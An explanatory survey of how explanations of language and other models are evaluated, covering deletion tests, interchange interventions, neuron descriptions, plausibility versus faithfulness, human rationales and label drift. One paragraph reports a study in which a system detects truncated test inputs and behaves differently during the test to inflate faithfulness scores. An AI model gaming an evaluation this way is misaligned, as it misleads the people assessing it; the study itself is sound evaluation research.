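Suppose a researcher can tell from the classifier's activations whether a comment uses British or American spelling. The classifier then encodes the spelling, but may not use it to score rudeness. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that a useful predictor need not be something the model uses. To find out whether the classifier uses the spelling, the researcher has to change the part of the activations that carries it and see whether the score changes.

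Even if an intervention changes the model's output, the researcher may not have found the only place where the model stores the information. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) examined small sets of neurons that predict when a language model will hallucinate, or present something false as fact. Altering these neurons had more effect than altering random ones in the same layer. But these were not the only neurons that could have been selected, so the result didn't show that hallucination was located in them.

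### Deleting the marked words

For highlighted words, the simplest intervention is to delete words from the text. DeYoung and colleagues defined two deletion tests for their ERASER benchmark. Let m(x) be the probability the model assigns to its original output given the whole text x, and let r be the highlighted words.

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A good highlight has high comprehensiveness, meaning that removing the marked words greatly lowers the probability of the predicted label. It also has a sufficiency score near zero, meaning that the marked words alone produce nearly the same probability as the full text. Suppose a classifier gives "Brilliant question. Did you think of it all by yourself?" a 0.90 probability of being rude. Removing the words in a good highlight would bring that probability well below 0.90, while keeping only those words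 would leave it close to 0.90.

| Highlight | Probability from the highlight alone | Probability without the highlight | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Brilliant" | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| "all by yourself" | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| "Did you think of it all by yourself" | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

The first highlight fails both tests and the third passes both. The second is enough to produce the prediction, but so is the rest of the reply. Its low comprehensiveness therefore shows only that the classifier could make the same prediction without "all by yourself", not that the phrase had no influence.

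Longer highlights have an advantage, since marking the whole reply would give a perfect sufficiency score. For methods that rank every word, DeYoung and colleagues therefore average the scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. They also report scores for a random ranking, which real methods do not always beat. On movie reviews, ranking words by gradients scored 0.142 for comprehensiveness, well above the 0.058 for a random ranking. On the sentence pairs of e-SNLI, ranking words by the model's attention scored 0.583 for sufficiency, worse than the 0.487 for a random ranking. DeYoung and colleagues say that how best to measure faithfulness is an open question.

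### Text unlike anything in training

The main objection to deletion tests is that the remaining text may be unlike anything in the model's training data, such as a forum reply consisting only of the words "all by yourself". If the classifier becomes less confident, the deletion may have removed evidence the prediction depended on, or the classifier may just handle fragments badly.

*GInX-Eval* (2023) found this problem in models that classify molecules. After the researchers cut toxic molecules down to the parts that an explanation marked, the model's internal representations of them looked more like those of non-toxic molecules. A wrong prediction for a fragment could mean either that the explanation had marked the wrong atoms or that the fragment's odd shape had misled the model.

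Developers could also inflate their scores by exploiting the oddness of the cut texts. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) did this with a detector that tells whole texts from cut ones, so that a system can behave differently during the test. On a set of medical articles, comprehensiveness rose from 0.16 to 0.66 for LIME's highlights and from 0.05 to 0.65 for randomly chosen words. The system's performance on the task itself did not change.

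One reply is to retrain the model on texts with the marked words removed, so that such texts are no longer unfamiliar to it. If the words were important, the retrained model should do worse. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) describes two problems with this. The result may not apply to the deployed model, because retraining produces a different model. And if the data contain several clues to the same answer, the retrained model can rely on another clue, which makes a correct explanation look wrong.

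A gentler approach is to weaken words instead of deleting them. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) randomly masks part of the list of numbers that represents each word, in proportion to the word's supposed importance. This keeps the input closer to ordinary text, though partly masked words don't occur in ordinary use either. Replacing "Brilliant" with "Good" avoids this problem almost entirely, but it only tests whether the classifier treats those two words differently.

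### Swapping activations between two inputs

Researchers can also leave the text alone and change the activations. In an interchange intervention, they replace an activation with the value it has on another input. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a neuron that supposedly represents years:

1. Choose a task that depends on the year and that the model always gets right, such as completing "The year after Y is".
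2. Run the model on a source prompt, "The year after 2000 is", and record the neuron's activation.
3. Run it on a base prompt, "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded value. Let the rest of the calculation proceed as usual.
4. Check the answer. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001. If it is still 2024, or is something else, the neuron does not represent the year in a form that the model uses for this task.

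The model itself did at least produce the inserted value. Researchers repeat the swap for many pairs of prompts and report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs that give the expected answer.

The expected answer comes from a theory about how the model works, here a small algorithm that reads the year, stores it and adds one. Replacing the stored 2023 with 2000 makes the algorithm output 2001. If the network and the algorithm respond the same way to every matching swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, a simpler account of the same causes and effects. Few networks match an algorithm perfectly, so *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses interchange intervention accuracy as a graded measure of how faithful the algorithm is.

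A network may spread the year over many neurons, so swapping the value of any one of them will have little effect. Distributed alignment search deals with this by learning a rotation of the activations to find directions that each combine multiple neurons, then swapping the values along those directions.

### GPT-4's neuron descriptions

Huang and colleagues used observation and intervention to test GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions with simulation scores of at least 0.8.

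In the first test, GPT-3.5 listed words and phrases that fitted each description, and the researchers checked whether the neuron responded to them in sentences. They also looked for words that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fitted the description. On average, neurons responded to 64% of the words that fitted their descriptions (the precision), and the descriptions fitted 50% of the words that activated the neurons (the recall). One neuron described as responding to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". The descriptions still did far better than random ones, with an average F1 of 0.56 compared with 0.

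Within this sample, descriptions with higher simulation scores did not tend to have higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1). That may be partly because all the simulation scores were high. But Huang and colleagues also show how a half-wrong description can get a perfect simulation score. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", and its description is "year 2000 and 2001". OpenAI computed the score from ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. The mistake can lower the score only if "2001" appears in one of them. If one passage in 1,000 contains it, the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. A test with equal numbers of sentences containing "2000" and "2001" would expose the mistake, because the description's precision would be only 0.50.

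The intervention test covered about 80,000 neurons whose descriptions mentioned numbers, verbs, times or places. The tasks included naming a country's capital, changing a verb's tense and converting miles to kilometres. The researchers swapped the activations of a growing share of the neurons in a layer, starting with those whose descriptions seemed most reliable. On most tasks, this changed the answers about as often as swapping the activations of randomly chosen neurons. Only swaps of neurons described as responding to numbers changed the answers more often than random swaps.

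The concepts were still present in those layers. Swapping neurons chosen instead because their activations closely tracked the concept had much larger effects. In the first layer, the top 20% of these neurons accounted for 80% of the causal effect. GPT-4's descriptions had therefore mostly failed to identify the neurons that mattered. Huang and colleagues found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour, so single neurons may also have been the wrong thing to describe.

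These results are now mainly of historical interest because they concern a 2019 model and descriptions from 2023. Later projects mostly describe features from sparse autoencoders and similar networks, and some also describe how a feature affects the output.

### Testing what a feature does to the output

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that is active on sentences about business competition. When the feature is amplified, the model writes about war. Both facts are needed to see the feature's apparent role, which is to promote phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

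Researchers have tested descriptions of a feature by amplifying it while the model continues an open-ended prompt such as "I think". They do the same with two random features, then have a language model pick which of the three sets of texts fits the description. Guessing would be right a third of the time. For one group of features in the model Gemma 2, descriptions based on the passages that activate a feature were matched correctly 49% of the time, compared with 55% to 57% for descriptions based on the words a feature promotes. Descriptions based on activating passages did better when the test was to predict what activates the feature. Combining both kinds of evidence generally gave the best results on both tests.

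Explanations that are better at predicting a feature's activations can be worse at predicting its effects. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that Paulo and colleagues found a negative correlation between several scores for predicting activations and an intervention score. A feature's position in the model may partly explain this. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that features in early layers tend to be closely tied to particular inputs, while features with clear effects on the output appear in later layers.

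*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, describes tests of a feature's effect on the output as the most rigorous kind. One such test, used by Boggust and colleagues, compares the text a model generates when a feature is amplified with the text it generates when the feature is switched off. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, used the same measure and got low scores for every description method they tried, in almost all layers. They attribute this to redundancy, because other parts of the model can do the same job as the altered feature, and suggest altering groups of features together. If they are right, a description may be accurate even when changing the feature has little effect, just as "all by yourself" could influence the classifier without being necessary.

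High scores need care as well, because amplification can push a feature far beyond its usual level. The experiment then shows what the feature can do, which may differ from what it does in ordinary use. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* recommends several controls:

- edits that should have no effect
- equally large edits elsewhere
- replacement values taken from ordinary inputs
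- a check for side effects.

Even a well-controlled effect, it adds, supports a claim about the edit, and explaining the unedited model takes further evidence.

### Swaps that succeed for the wrong reason

Interchange interventions use values from ordinary inputs, but they can mislead too. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a language model that correctly continues "The key next to the counter" with "is" and "The keys next to the counter" with "are". They add a neuron that is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. This neuron encodes gender, but nothing in the model reads it.

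A researcher now searches for a direction that makes the verb depend on the subject's gender. They can find one by combining the unused gender neuron with the direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural, at 45 degrees to each. If the base is "The man next to the counter" and the source is "The woman next to the counter", the two differ by 2 on the gender neuron and not at all on the number direction. But a swap along the combined direction changes both by 1, and the shift towards the plural may be enough to change "is" to "are". The experiment then wrongly suggests that the model uses plural verbs for women.

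Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They found examples in pretrained models for grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, without adding any neurons. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

The risk grows as researchers have more freedom in how they search. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) showed that researchers can match any network to any algorithm if they may translate activations into the algorithm's variables in any way they like. The parasite features show that even simple linear translations carry this risk. Testing the same direction in new sentences and on related tasks may help, since a real mechanism for choosing verbs should work in more than one kind of sentence.

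Swaps can also create combinations of activations that no ordinary input produces, even though each inserted value is ordinary. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that this happens often. It is sometimes harmless, but it can also activate normally inactive parts of the model, so that the model gives the expected answer through a mechanism it never uses on ordinary inputs.

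### References known by construction

To find out how often a test gives the wrong result, researchers need cases where they already know the right one. They can create such cases by building the data or the model themselves.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, start from artificial pictures of birds made up of parts such as wings, a beak and a tail. Combinations of parts define the classes. To measure how much the wings matter to a classifier, the researchers remove them, fill the gap with the background and record the change in the output:

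importance of a part = output for the whole bird − output without that part

The training data include birds with missing parts, so these pictures resemble those the classifier was trained on. This answers the main objection to deletion tests, but only for models trained this way. The researchers made similar tests for silhouettes of the birds, for time series made by turning the silhouettes' outlines into sequences of numbers, and for tables of numbers.

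Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish what affects the model's output from what determines the label in the data. They use what affects the model's output as their reference, so they do not have to assume the model learned the intended rule. Their time-series classifier had an F1 of only 0.63, but the reference still describes what the classifier did.

They tested nine explanation methods, though not every method on every kind of data. The table gives the average similarity between the importance that four of these methods assigned and the reference, where 1 is a perfect match.

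| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | not tested | 0.980 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | not tested |

No method performed consistently well, and the ranking of methods also depended on the measure. LIME had the lowest similarity on silhouettes but the highest score for ranking important areas above random ones (0.932, where chance is 0.5). It could separate the bird from the background without identifying which parts of the bird mattered.

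Gradient's near-perfect result on tables is less impressive than it looks because the method and the reference were almost the same calculation. The reference was the change in output when a value fell by one step out of 100, and a gradient measures how the output responds to a tiny change. LIME replaced values with zero, a different intervention that could give a different answer even if LIME carried it out perfectly. A reference known by construction is therefore correct only for the intervention that defines it.

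Other researchers build the mechanism into the model. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained small networks resembling language models to carry out known algorithms in chosen components, and prevented all other components from affecting the output. They then tested whether methods for finding mechanisms could identify the chosen components. If a method fails this test, the error is clearly in the method, but success is weaker evidence that it works on ordinary models, where other components are free to affect the output.

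### From built models to ordinary ones

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues see synthetic tests as a complement to evaluations in real applications, because artificial data may lack the complexity of real data. For example, a bird's wings are easy to remove cleanly, while removing a word can change the meaning of the whole sentence.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, came closer to ordinary conditions by adding small pathways to four pretrained language models with up to 7 billion parameters. These pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could become active when an intervention pushed the model's activations outside their normal range. By switching the pathways off, Liu and Chen could tell which interventions had succeeded only because of the pathways.

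The models had to choose between "he" and "she" in one task and between "is" and "are" in the other. On the pronoun task, when distributed alignment search ran on models with the more visible kinds of planted pathway, 81% to 100% of its successes depended mainly on those pathways. The search was optimized only to find a direction that gave the right answers, and the planted pathways made one easy to find. Checking how far an altered activation lay from ordinary ones did not help, since on this task the swaps that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to ordinary activations than the other successful swaps.

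Liu and Chen devised a better check. They forced neurons in later layers to stay within the range they normally have when the model gives that answer, then measured how much of the decision was lost. The check identified the false successes well when individual neurons had left their normal range, but it was much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

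Liu and Chen also ran the check on the original models, without planted pathways. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range, which suggests that the planted pathways greatly exaggerate how often this kind of failure occurs. In one experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, however, they deliberately barred the search from the directions most likely to hold the real mechanism, and about 30% of successes on the verb task depended on neurons outside their normal range. These are only candidates for false successes, because nobody knows the right verdict in an unmodified model. The low rates for GPT-2 and Pythia are also uncertain, since the check can miss unusual combinations of neurons that each stay within their normal range.

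## Whether human reasons and model reasons coincide

The first disagreement is over whether a match with human rationales is evidence about a model. It is evidence only if the match would have been less likely had the model worked differently. Suppose an annotator marks "all by yourself" in the forum reply and an explanation method marks the same words. If developers trained the method on human highlights, it would probably have marked those words whatever the classifier did. The match is stronger evidence if the method used only the classifier's gradients, though even then the method may simply favour the kinds of words that people mark.

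Many researchers evaluate explanations by their plausibility, meaning how well they match human reasons. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023), a critique of this practice in explainable AI (XAI), cites a review of explanation methods proposed between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 papers that evaluated a method quantitatively, 68 used plausibility, making it the most common of 12 criteria.

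### The case against plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg warned that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give a judge. One that looked absurd would at least give the judge a reason to doubt the model.

The argument holds only if the judge treats the explanation as an account of the model, acts on it, and has no way of noticing that it is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg cite a study in which even experts trusted explanations too much. But a doctor might treat a highlighted area of a scan only as a suggestion of where to look, and could then judge that area without knowing whether the model relied on it. The argument also doesn't imply that plausible explanations are usually unfaithful.

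The 2023 critique assumes that explanations are reasonably faithful and still objects to plausibility. Its argument also requires that people accept a model's answer more readily when the explanation is plausible, and that developers choose explanation methods for their plausibility without checking whether plausibility is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If both are true, more of the wrong answers will come with convincing explanations, since every model makes mistakes.

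The critique also proves a limit on what such explanations can achieve. Suppose a model is right in 90% of cases and a doctor working alone is right in 80%, and that the doctor is equally accurate on all the cases. If the doctor accepts 70% of the model's answers, regardless of whether they are right, and decides the rest alone, together they are right in 87% of cases (0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 80%). This is worse than the model by itself, and no other rate of acceptance would take them above 90%. If the doctor instead accepts 95% of the model's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, they reach about 94%. Plausibility can therefore help the pair beat the model only if it is a sign that the answer is right.

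The critique tests the premise about acceptance with data from 35 neurosurgeons, who graded brain tumours on MRI scans with the help of a model. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated how closely the area highlighted by an explanation matched their clinical judgement. The average rating was 6.45 for the 649 decisions that agreed with the model and 3.82 for the 95 that did not. The gap remained after adjusting for how easy each scan was. But surgeons who already agreed with the model may have rated its explanations more generously, so the plausible explanations may not have changed many minds.

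In a second test, on 16 explanation methods for a similar model, the methods with the most plausible explanations on average also produced the most convincing explanations of wrong answers. This result is nearly automatic, because a method that is more plausible in general will tend to be more plausible when the model is wrong. The methods also differed in faithfulness, which violates the test's starting assumption, as the critique acknowledges.

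It is unclear how well people can spot a model's wrong answers from its explanations. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) found that when language models labelled classroom talk, correct labels tended to come with concise reasons that cited something observable, while wrong labels came with more hedging and padding. That pattern can help a developer find errors even if the reasons are unfaithful. In *Typological Feature Prediction with Large Language Models* (2026), a language model predicted grammatical features of languages. When most annotators judged its rationale flawed, its prediction was still right 87% of the time, though always giving the more common answer might have done as well on those cases.

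The critique's last objection is that plausibility can't measure faithfulness, because plausibility depends on how well an explanation matches what people think, and faithfulness depends on how well it matches the model. For a given explanation, the two are independent. Plausible explanations could still tend to be faithful, though, because if a model relies on the same words as people do, a faithful explanation of it will also be plausible. We can only learn how often that happens from experiments.

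### Human rationales in deletion tests

If models relied on the words that people mark, human rationales should do well in deletion tests. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, checked this on six datasets: personal attacks on Wikipedia, two sets of film reviews, reading comprehension, fact-checking and e-SNLI's sentence pairs. They used two simple statistical models (logistic regression and random forests), an LSTM (an older kind of neural network) and RoBERTa (a 2019 language model similar to BERT). They defined sufficiency as 1 minus the fall in confidence when only the rationale is left, so higher is better here.

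Human rationales often scored poorly. In five of the six datasets, they were less sufficient for RoBERTa, which was generally the most accurate model, than for logistic regression or random forests. Their comprehensiveness was between 0.3 and 0.5 for RoBERTa and far lower for the simpler models.

These numbers are old, but the problem of interpreting them remains. RoBERTa's lower sufficiency doesn't show that its reasons were less like people's. If a model's confidence hardly changes whatever text it receives, any rationale will look sufficient but not comprehensive.

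Carton and colleagues correct for this by also giving the model an empty text, which reveals its default answer:

corrected sufficiency = (sufficiency of the rationale − sufficiency of an empty text) ÷ (1 − sufficiency of an empty text)

They correct comprehensiveness by dividing it by the fall in confidence when all the text is removed. Suppose the forum classifier gives an empty comment a 0.85 probability of being polite and a 0.15 probability of being rude.

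| | Polite comment | Rude comment |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the label, whole comment | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Confidence in the label, rationale alone | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Confidence in the label, empty comment | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Sufficiency of the rationale | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| Sufficiency of an empty comment | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| Corrected sufficiency | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The polite comment's rationale adds almost nothing to the classifier's default prediction, although it seems to be the better rationale before the correction.

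The correction made a large difference for Wikipedia comments that contained no attack, in which annotators had marked few or no words. The comment "makes sense. have a good one" had a sufficiency of 0.971 with no words marked, because RoBERTa classified comments as harmless by default. After the correction, rationales for harmless comments were barely better than an empty text. In the fact-checking data, rationales for refuted claims had seemed more comprehensive than those for supported claims, but the correction largely removed the difference.

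A fall in confidence also need not mean a fall in accuracy. On the reading comprehension questions, RoBERTa was less confident when it had only the marked sentences, yet it answered more questions correctly. On e-SNLI its accuracy fell sharply, but improved when Carton and colleagues retrained it on the marked words alone. Part of the original fall may therefore have come from the unfamiliar format. (The improvement is itself doubtful, because the position of the highlights in e-SNLI gives away part of the answer.)

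### Evidence that plausible explanations are more faithful

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, found a positive correlation between plausibility and a measure of faithfulness based on activation patching. In this technique, researchers restore a model's original activations one place at a time after changing its input. The test went as follows:

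1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The researchers replace a few words in the question so that the right answer changes.
3. They restore the original activation at one layer and position, and record how far this brings back the original answer. They repeat this for other layers and positions, which gives a map of the places that mattered for the answer.
4. They make a second map in the same way for the explanation.
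5. The faithfulness score is the similarity of the two maps, where 1 means the same pattern.

Yeo and colleagues had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, rate the plausibility of the explanations. Across six versions of the model Gemma 2, higher plausibility ratings correlated with higher faithfulness scores on e-SNLI and, more strongly, on a test of common sense. They urge caution because the sample was small.

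The comparison was also across whole models, and the more capable ones may have done better at everything. On the common-sense test, the smallest version without chat training was right 52% of the time and had a faithfulness score of −0.06, while the largest chat version was right 95% of the time and scored 0.51. The comparison doesn't show whether a single model's more plausible explanations are more faithful than its less plausible ones, which a user would need to know to decide whether to believe a particular explanation. Similar maps are also weaker evidence than they may seem, because an explanation can depend on the same activations as the answer and still misdescribe what the model did with them.

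Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, trained three open language models on each task for ten rounds. After each round they measured accuracy and the match between human rationales and the words that a gradient-based method picked out. The correlation between accuracy and this match was 0.70, 0.90 and 0.97 for the three models on fact-checking, and 0.58, 0.61 and −0.09 on short medical biographies. The researchers found no clear trend when they asked the models to name the important words themselves.

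The gradient results fit the idea that a model comes to rely on the same words people do as it learns a task. But the match on fact-checking was still poor after training, with F1 scores of 0.36 to 0.39 compared with 0.34 for random words. The researchers also had the method explain the correct label even when the model had chosen another, so the scores are a weaker guide to the model's decisions.

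A model's choice of words can be faithful even when it matches people's choices poorly. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, asked language models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, to mark the words that supported their answers. On English film reviews, agreement with human rationales was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 kappa. On news articles that might describe the abuse of vulnerable workers, where there are fewer telltale keywords, it was only 0.12 to 0.17. Overall, masking the words that the models had marked reduced their confidence at least as much as masking the words that people had marked. These tests included only questions that the models had answered correctly, so they provide little evidence about how models explain their mistakes.

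### Cancer specialists' rationales

One might expect experts' reasons to match a good model's reasons more closely than crowdworkers' do. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability*, used 128,649 pathology reports from American cancer registries and 99,125 passages that specialists had marked as showing where a cancer began. The average passage had about 14 words and covered 4% of its report. The researchers trained two versions of a medical language model on different parts of the reports and tested both on full reports.

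| Training text | Accuracy, standard version | Accuracy, version with added attention |
|---|---|---|
| Marked passages only | 80.1% | 78.0% |
| Reports without the marked passages | 88.1% | 90.0% |
| Full reports | 88.5% | 90.0% |

The experiment doesn't show that the specialists' reasons are almost irrelevant to the models. The models trained on short passages had to classify full reports, which were very unlike their training data. The close results in the other two rows show that the rest of a report usually contains enough evidence for the diagnosis, but a model trained on full reports could still rely on the marked passages when they are there. These passages also seem to have mattered slightly more for rare cancers, since leaving them out lowered the average F1 across cancer sites from 0.567 to 0.553 in one version and from 0.597 to 0.579 in the other.

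Metzner and colleagues also added the marked passages as extra training examples alongside the full reports. This raised accuracy by 0.3 and 0.4 percentage points in the two versions, while adding the same number of new reports raised it by 1.8 and 0.8 points. They recommend that developers who mainly want accuracy pay specialists to label more reports rather than mark reasons.

### Four causes of a mismatch

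Suppose an explanation method highlights the question mark in the forum reply, while annotators highlight "all by yourself". The method may be wrong about the classifier. If it is right, the question mark may be a cue that happened to appear with rude comments in the training data, or a valid cue that people had not noticed. Or the annotators may have noticed that the question form helps make the reply rude, but highlighted only the most obvious words.

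| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Bad explanation method | Change what the method marked, and compare with changes elsewhere | The output hardly responds to the marked part |
| Accidental cue | Use new data in which the accidental link is broken | The model's accuracy falls |
| Valid cue that people missed | Use new data from varied sources, with labels that don't depend on the annotators | The cue still predicts the label |
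| Incomplete human rationale | Show new annotators the text without the marked words | They still choose the same label |

It makes sense to test the explanation method first, because the tests for accidental and valid cues depend on the model actually using the cue. Language models' own accounts of their reasons often do badly on this first test. In *From Scoring to Explanations*, Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026) had language models rate teachers' feedback in classroom transcripts and, in a separate prompt, list the ten most influential sentences. Deleting these sentences typically changed the ratings less than deleting sentences chosen by SHAP, a method that estimates how much each part of an input contributes to the output. Because the models listed the sentences in a separate prompt, they may not have been describing the decision that produced the ratings.

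Asking a model for a rationale before its answer can change the answer. In an experiment on affordable housing, *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) found that doing so changed between a fifth and more than a third of the models' choices. The rationale may then explain a choice that the model would not otherwise have made.

Other methods can correctly identify parts of the input that a model uses but that aren't evidence for its answer. Brandl and Eberle found that gradient-based methods often gave the most weight to formatting, such as the marker that opens a text. A model may need that marker for its calculations, but it isn't evidence that a film review is positive.

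Deleting a cue can't show whether it is accidental or valid, since the output changes either way. The 2023 critique gives the example of a model that uses the flowers in the picture to tell bees from flies. To find out whether flowers are an accidental cue, a researcher could test the model on bees against a wall and flies on flowers. Even a cue that keeps predicting the label can be a bad basis for a decision. Asthma would still predict a low risk from pneumonia in any hospital that gave asthma patients extra care, but withholding that care because of the prediction would be dangerous.

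Incomplete human rationales are common. In one of Carton and colleagues' examples, the claim being checked is that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The annotator marked the evidence for the date but not the album's title, and the marked words had a sufficiency of only 0.005. In another example, a Wikipedia comment contained two insults and the annotator marked only one. Removing the marked insult had almost no effect, because the other was enough for the model. Asking for a fuller rationale won't necessarily produce a more accurate one because, as *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* points out, people may lack direct access to the processes that shaped their judgements.

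A mismatch between human and model reasons can have more than one cause. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained a model to predict from the facts of a case whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. They then extracted the model's reasons with two methods. The better method had a corrected sufficiency of 0.61 and a corrected comprehensiveness of 0.78, compared with 0.25 and 0.45 for random words. But a legal expert who saw only the text it extracted judged that in seven of ten cases the text neither supported a violation nor was enough to establish one. The expert judged the same of the other method's text in nine cases. Many of the extracts were scraps such as "000 . 8 . on 28".

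The deletion scores are some evidence that the better method found text the model used, although the method also marked more text than a human expert did, which tends to raise the scores. The model might rely on accidental cues such as paragraph numbers. A researcher could test this by renumbering the paragraphs in new cases and checking whether the model performs worse. Alternatively, the method may have found the right sentences but marked only parts of them, since the expert noticed that key terms sometimes fell just outside the marked text. If so, extending each marked fragment to its full sentence should make the same expert far more likely to accept it.

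## Labels that change while the model stays the same

A model's agreement with human labels can fall even though the model has not changed. Suppose a classifier marks 1,000 comments as "rude" or "not rude" and agrees with the human labels on 900 of them. A year later, people label the same comments again and 100 labels change. The classifier had agreed with 80 of those labels before they changed and disagreed with the other 20, so it now agrees with 840 labels (900 − 80 + 20). Anyone who compared only the two totals would think the classifier had got worse, though its outputs are the same.

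The fall doesn't show that the new labels are biased against the classifier. If 100 labels had flipped at random, about 90 of them would have been labels it agreed with, and its total would have fallen to about 820. Here, relabeling changed 20% of the labels it had disagreed with and 9% of those it had agreed with. That could happen if some of the old labels were wrong where the classifier was right.

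Label drift is a change over time in the labels that the same items would receive. (Some writers, including the survey *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change* (2024), use the term for a change in how common each label is. That can happen without any drift in the sense used here, for example when ruder people join a forum.)

### A changed definition

The meaning of a label can change. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls this "concept shift" and gives diagnostic criteria and job titles as examples.

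In November 2017, two American heart associations lowered the threshold for hypertension, or high blood pressure, from 140/90 to 130/80. Paul Muntner and colleagues applied both definitions to the same national survey data from 2011 to 2014. According to *Potential impacts of the 2017 American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association*, 31.9% of American adults had hypertension by the old definition and 45.6% by the new one. A model that reproduced the old labels perfectly would, by the new definition, miss hypertension in 13.7% of adults.

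A label for whether someone should take medication would have changed much less. The old guideline recommended medication for 34.3% of adults, including some below its threshold for hypertension, and the new one for 36.2%. *Implications of the 2025 AHA/ACC high blood pressure guidelines* (Sayed, Peterson and Navar, 2026) explains that this label has since changed again, because the 2025 guideline uses a different risk calculator and recommends treatment for more lower-risk adults. Medical labels therefore need to record which guideline they follow.

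### New instructions and new annotators

The instructions given to annotators can change while the intended definition of a label stays the same. *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca* (2025) describes a Turkish hate speech dataset whose annotators at first marked many offensive texts as neutral. They apparently did so because they agreed with what the texts said. The developers then improved the guidelines. If the new guidelines only made annotators apply the intended definition, those neutral labels were errors by the project's own standard.

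Relabelling often changes several things at once. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) relabelled HateXplain posts using the United Nations definition of hate speech. But the new annotators were the researchers, who also looked up information about the posts' writers and settled their disagreements by discussion. A changed label could be due to the new definition, the new annotators, the extra information or the discussion.

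In *BenCoDiC* (2026), experts checked 50,250 Bengali texts that other annotators had already labelled as bullying or not. This changed 3,280 labels (6.5%), 1,998 from "bullying" to "not bullying" and 1,282 the other way. The share of texts labelled as bullying fell by only 1.4 percentage points, so a developer who tracked only that share would have missed most of the changes.

Two groups of annotators will differ somewhat by chance. To allow for this, *Who and What?* (2026) suggests splitting one large pool at random into two similar halves and checking which labelling habits appear in both.

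### The same person asked twice

Researchers rarely check whether annotators agree with themselves. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported such a check. They then had 16 crowdworkers answer the same 200 questions twice, two weeks apart. The questions covered offensive language, sentiment, whether one sentence implies another, and whether a word refers to something. On average, people gave the same answer both times for 74.2% of the questions, ranging from 69.2% to 80.5% across the four tasks. Two different people agreed 66.7% of the time.

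Pairs of people disagreed on 33.3% of questions, and individuals changed their own answers on 25.8%. If everyone wavered in the same way, these two rates would be equal, and if everyone's views were fixed, the second would be zero. The results are closer to the first case, and wavering could account for about three quarters of the disagreement (25.8 ÷ 33.3). The share may be different for ordinary data, because Abercrombie and colleagues chose questions on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

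They had hoped that self-agreement would separate ambiguous items, on which people waver, from subjective ones, on which people hold different but stable views. But when two researchers judged which items were ambiguous or subjective, their judgements did not match the agreement figures, and the two often disagreed with each other.

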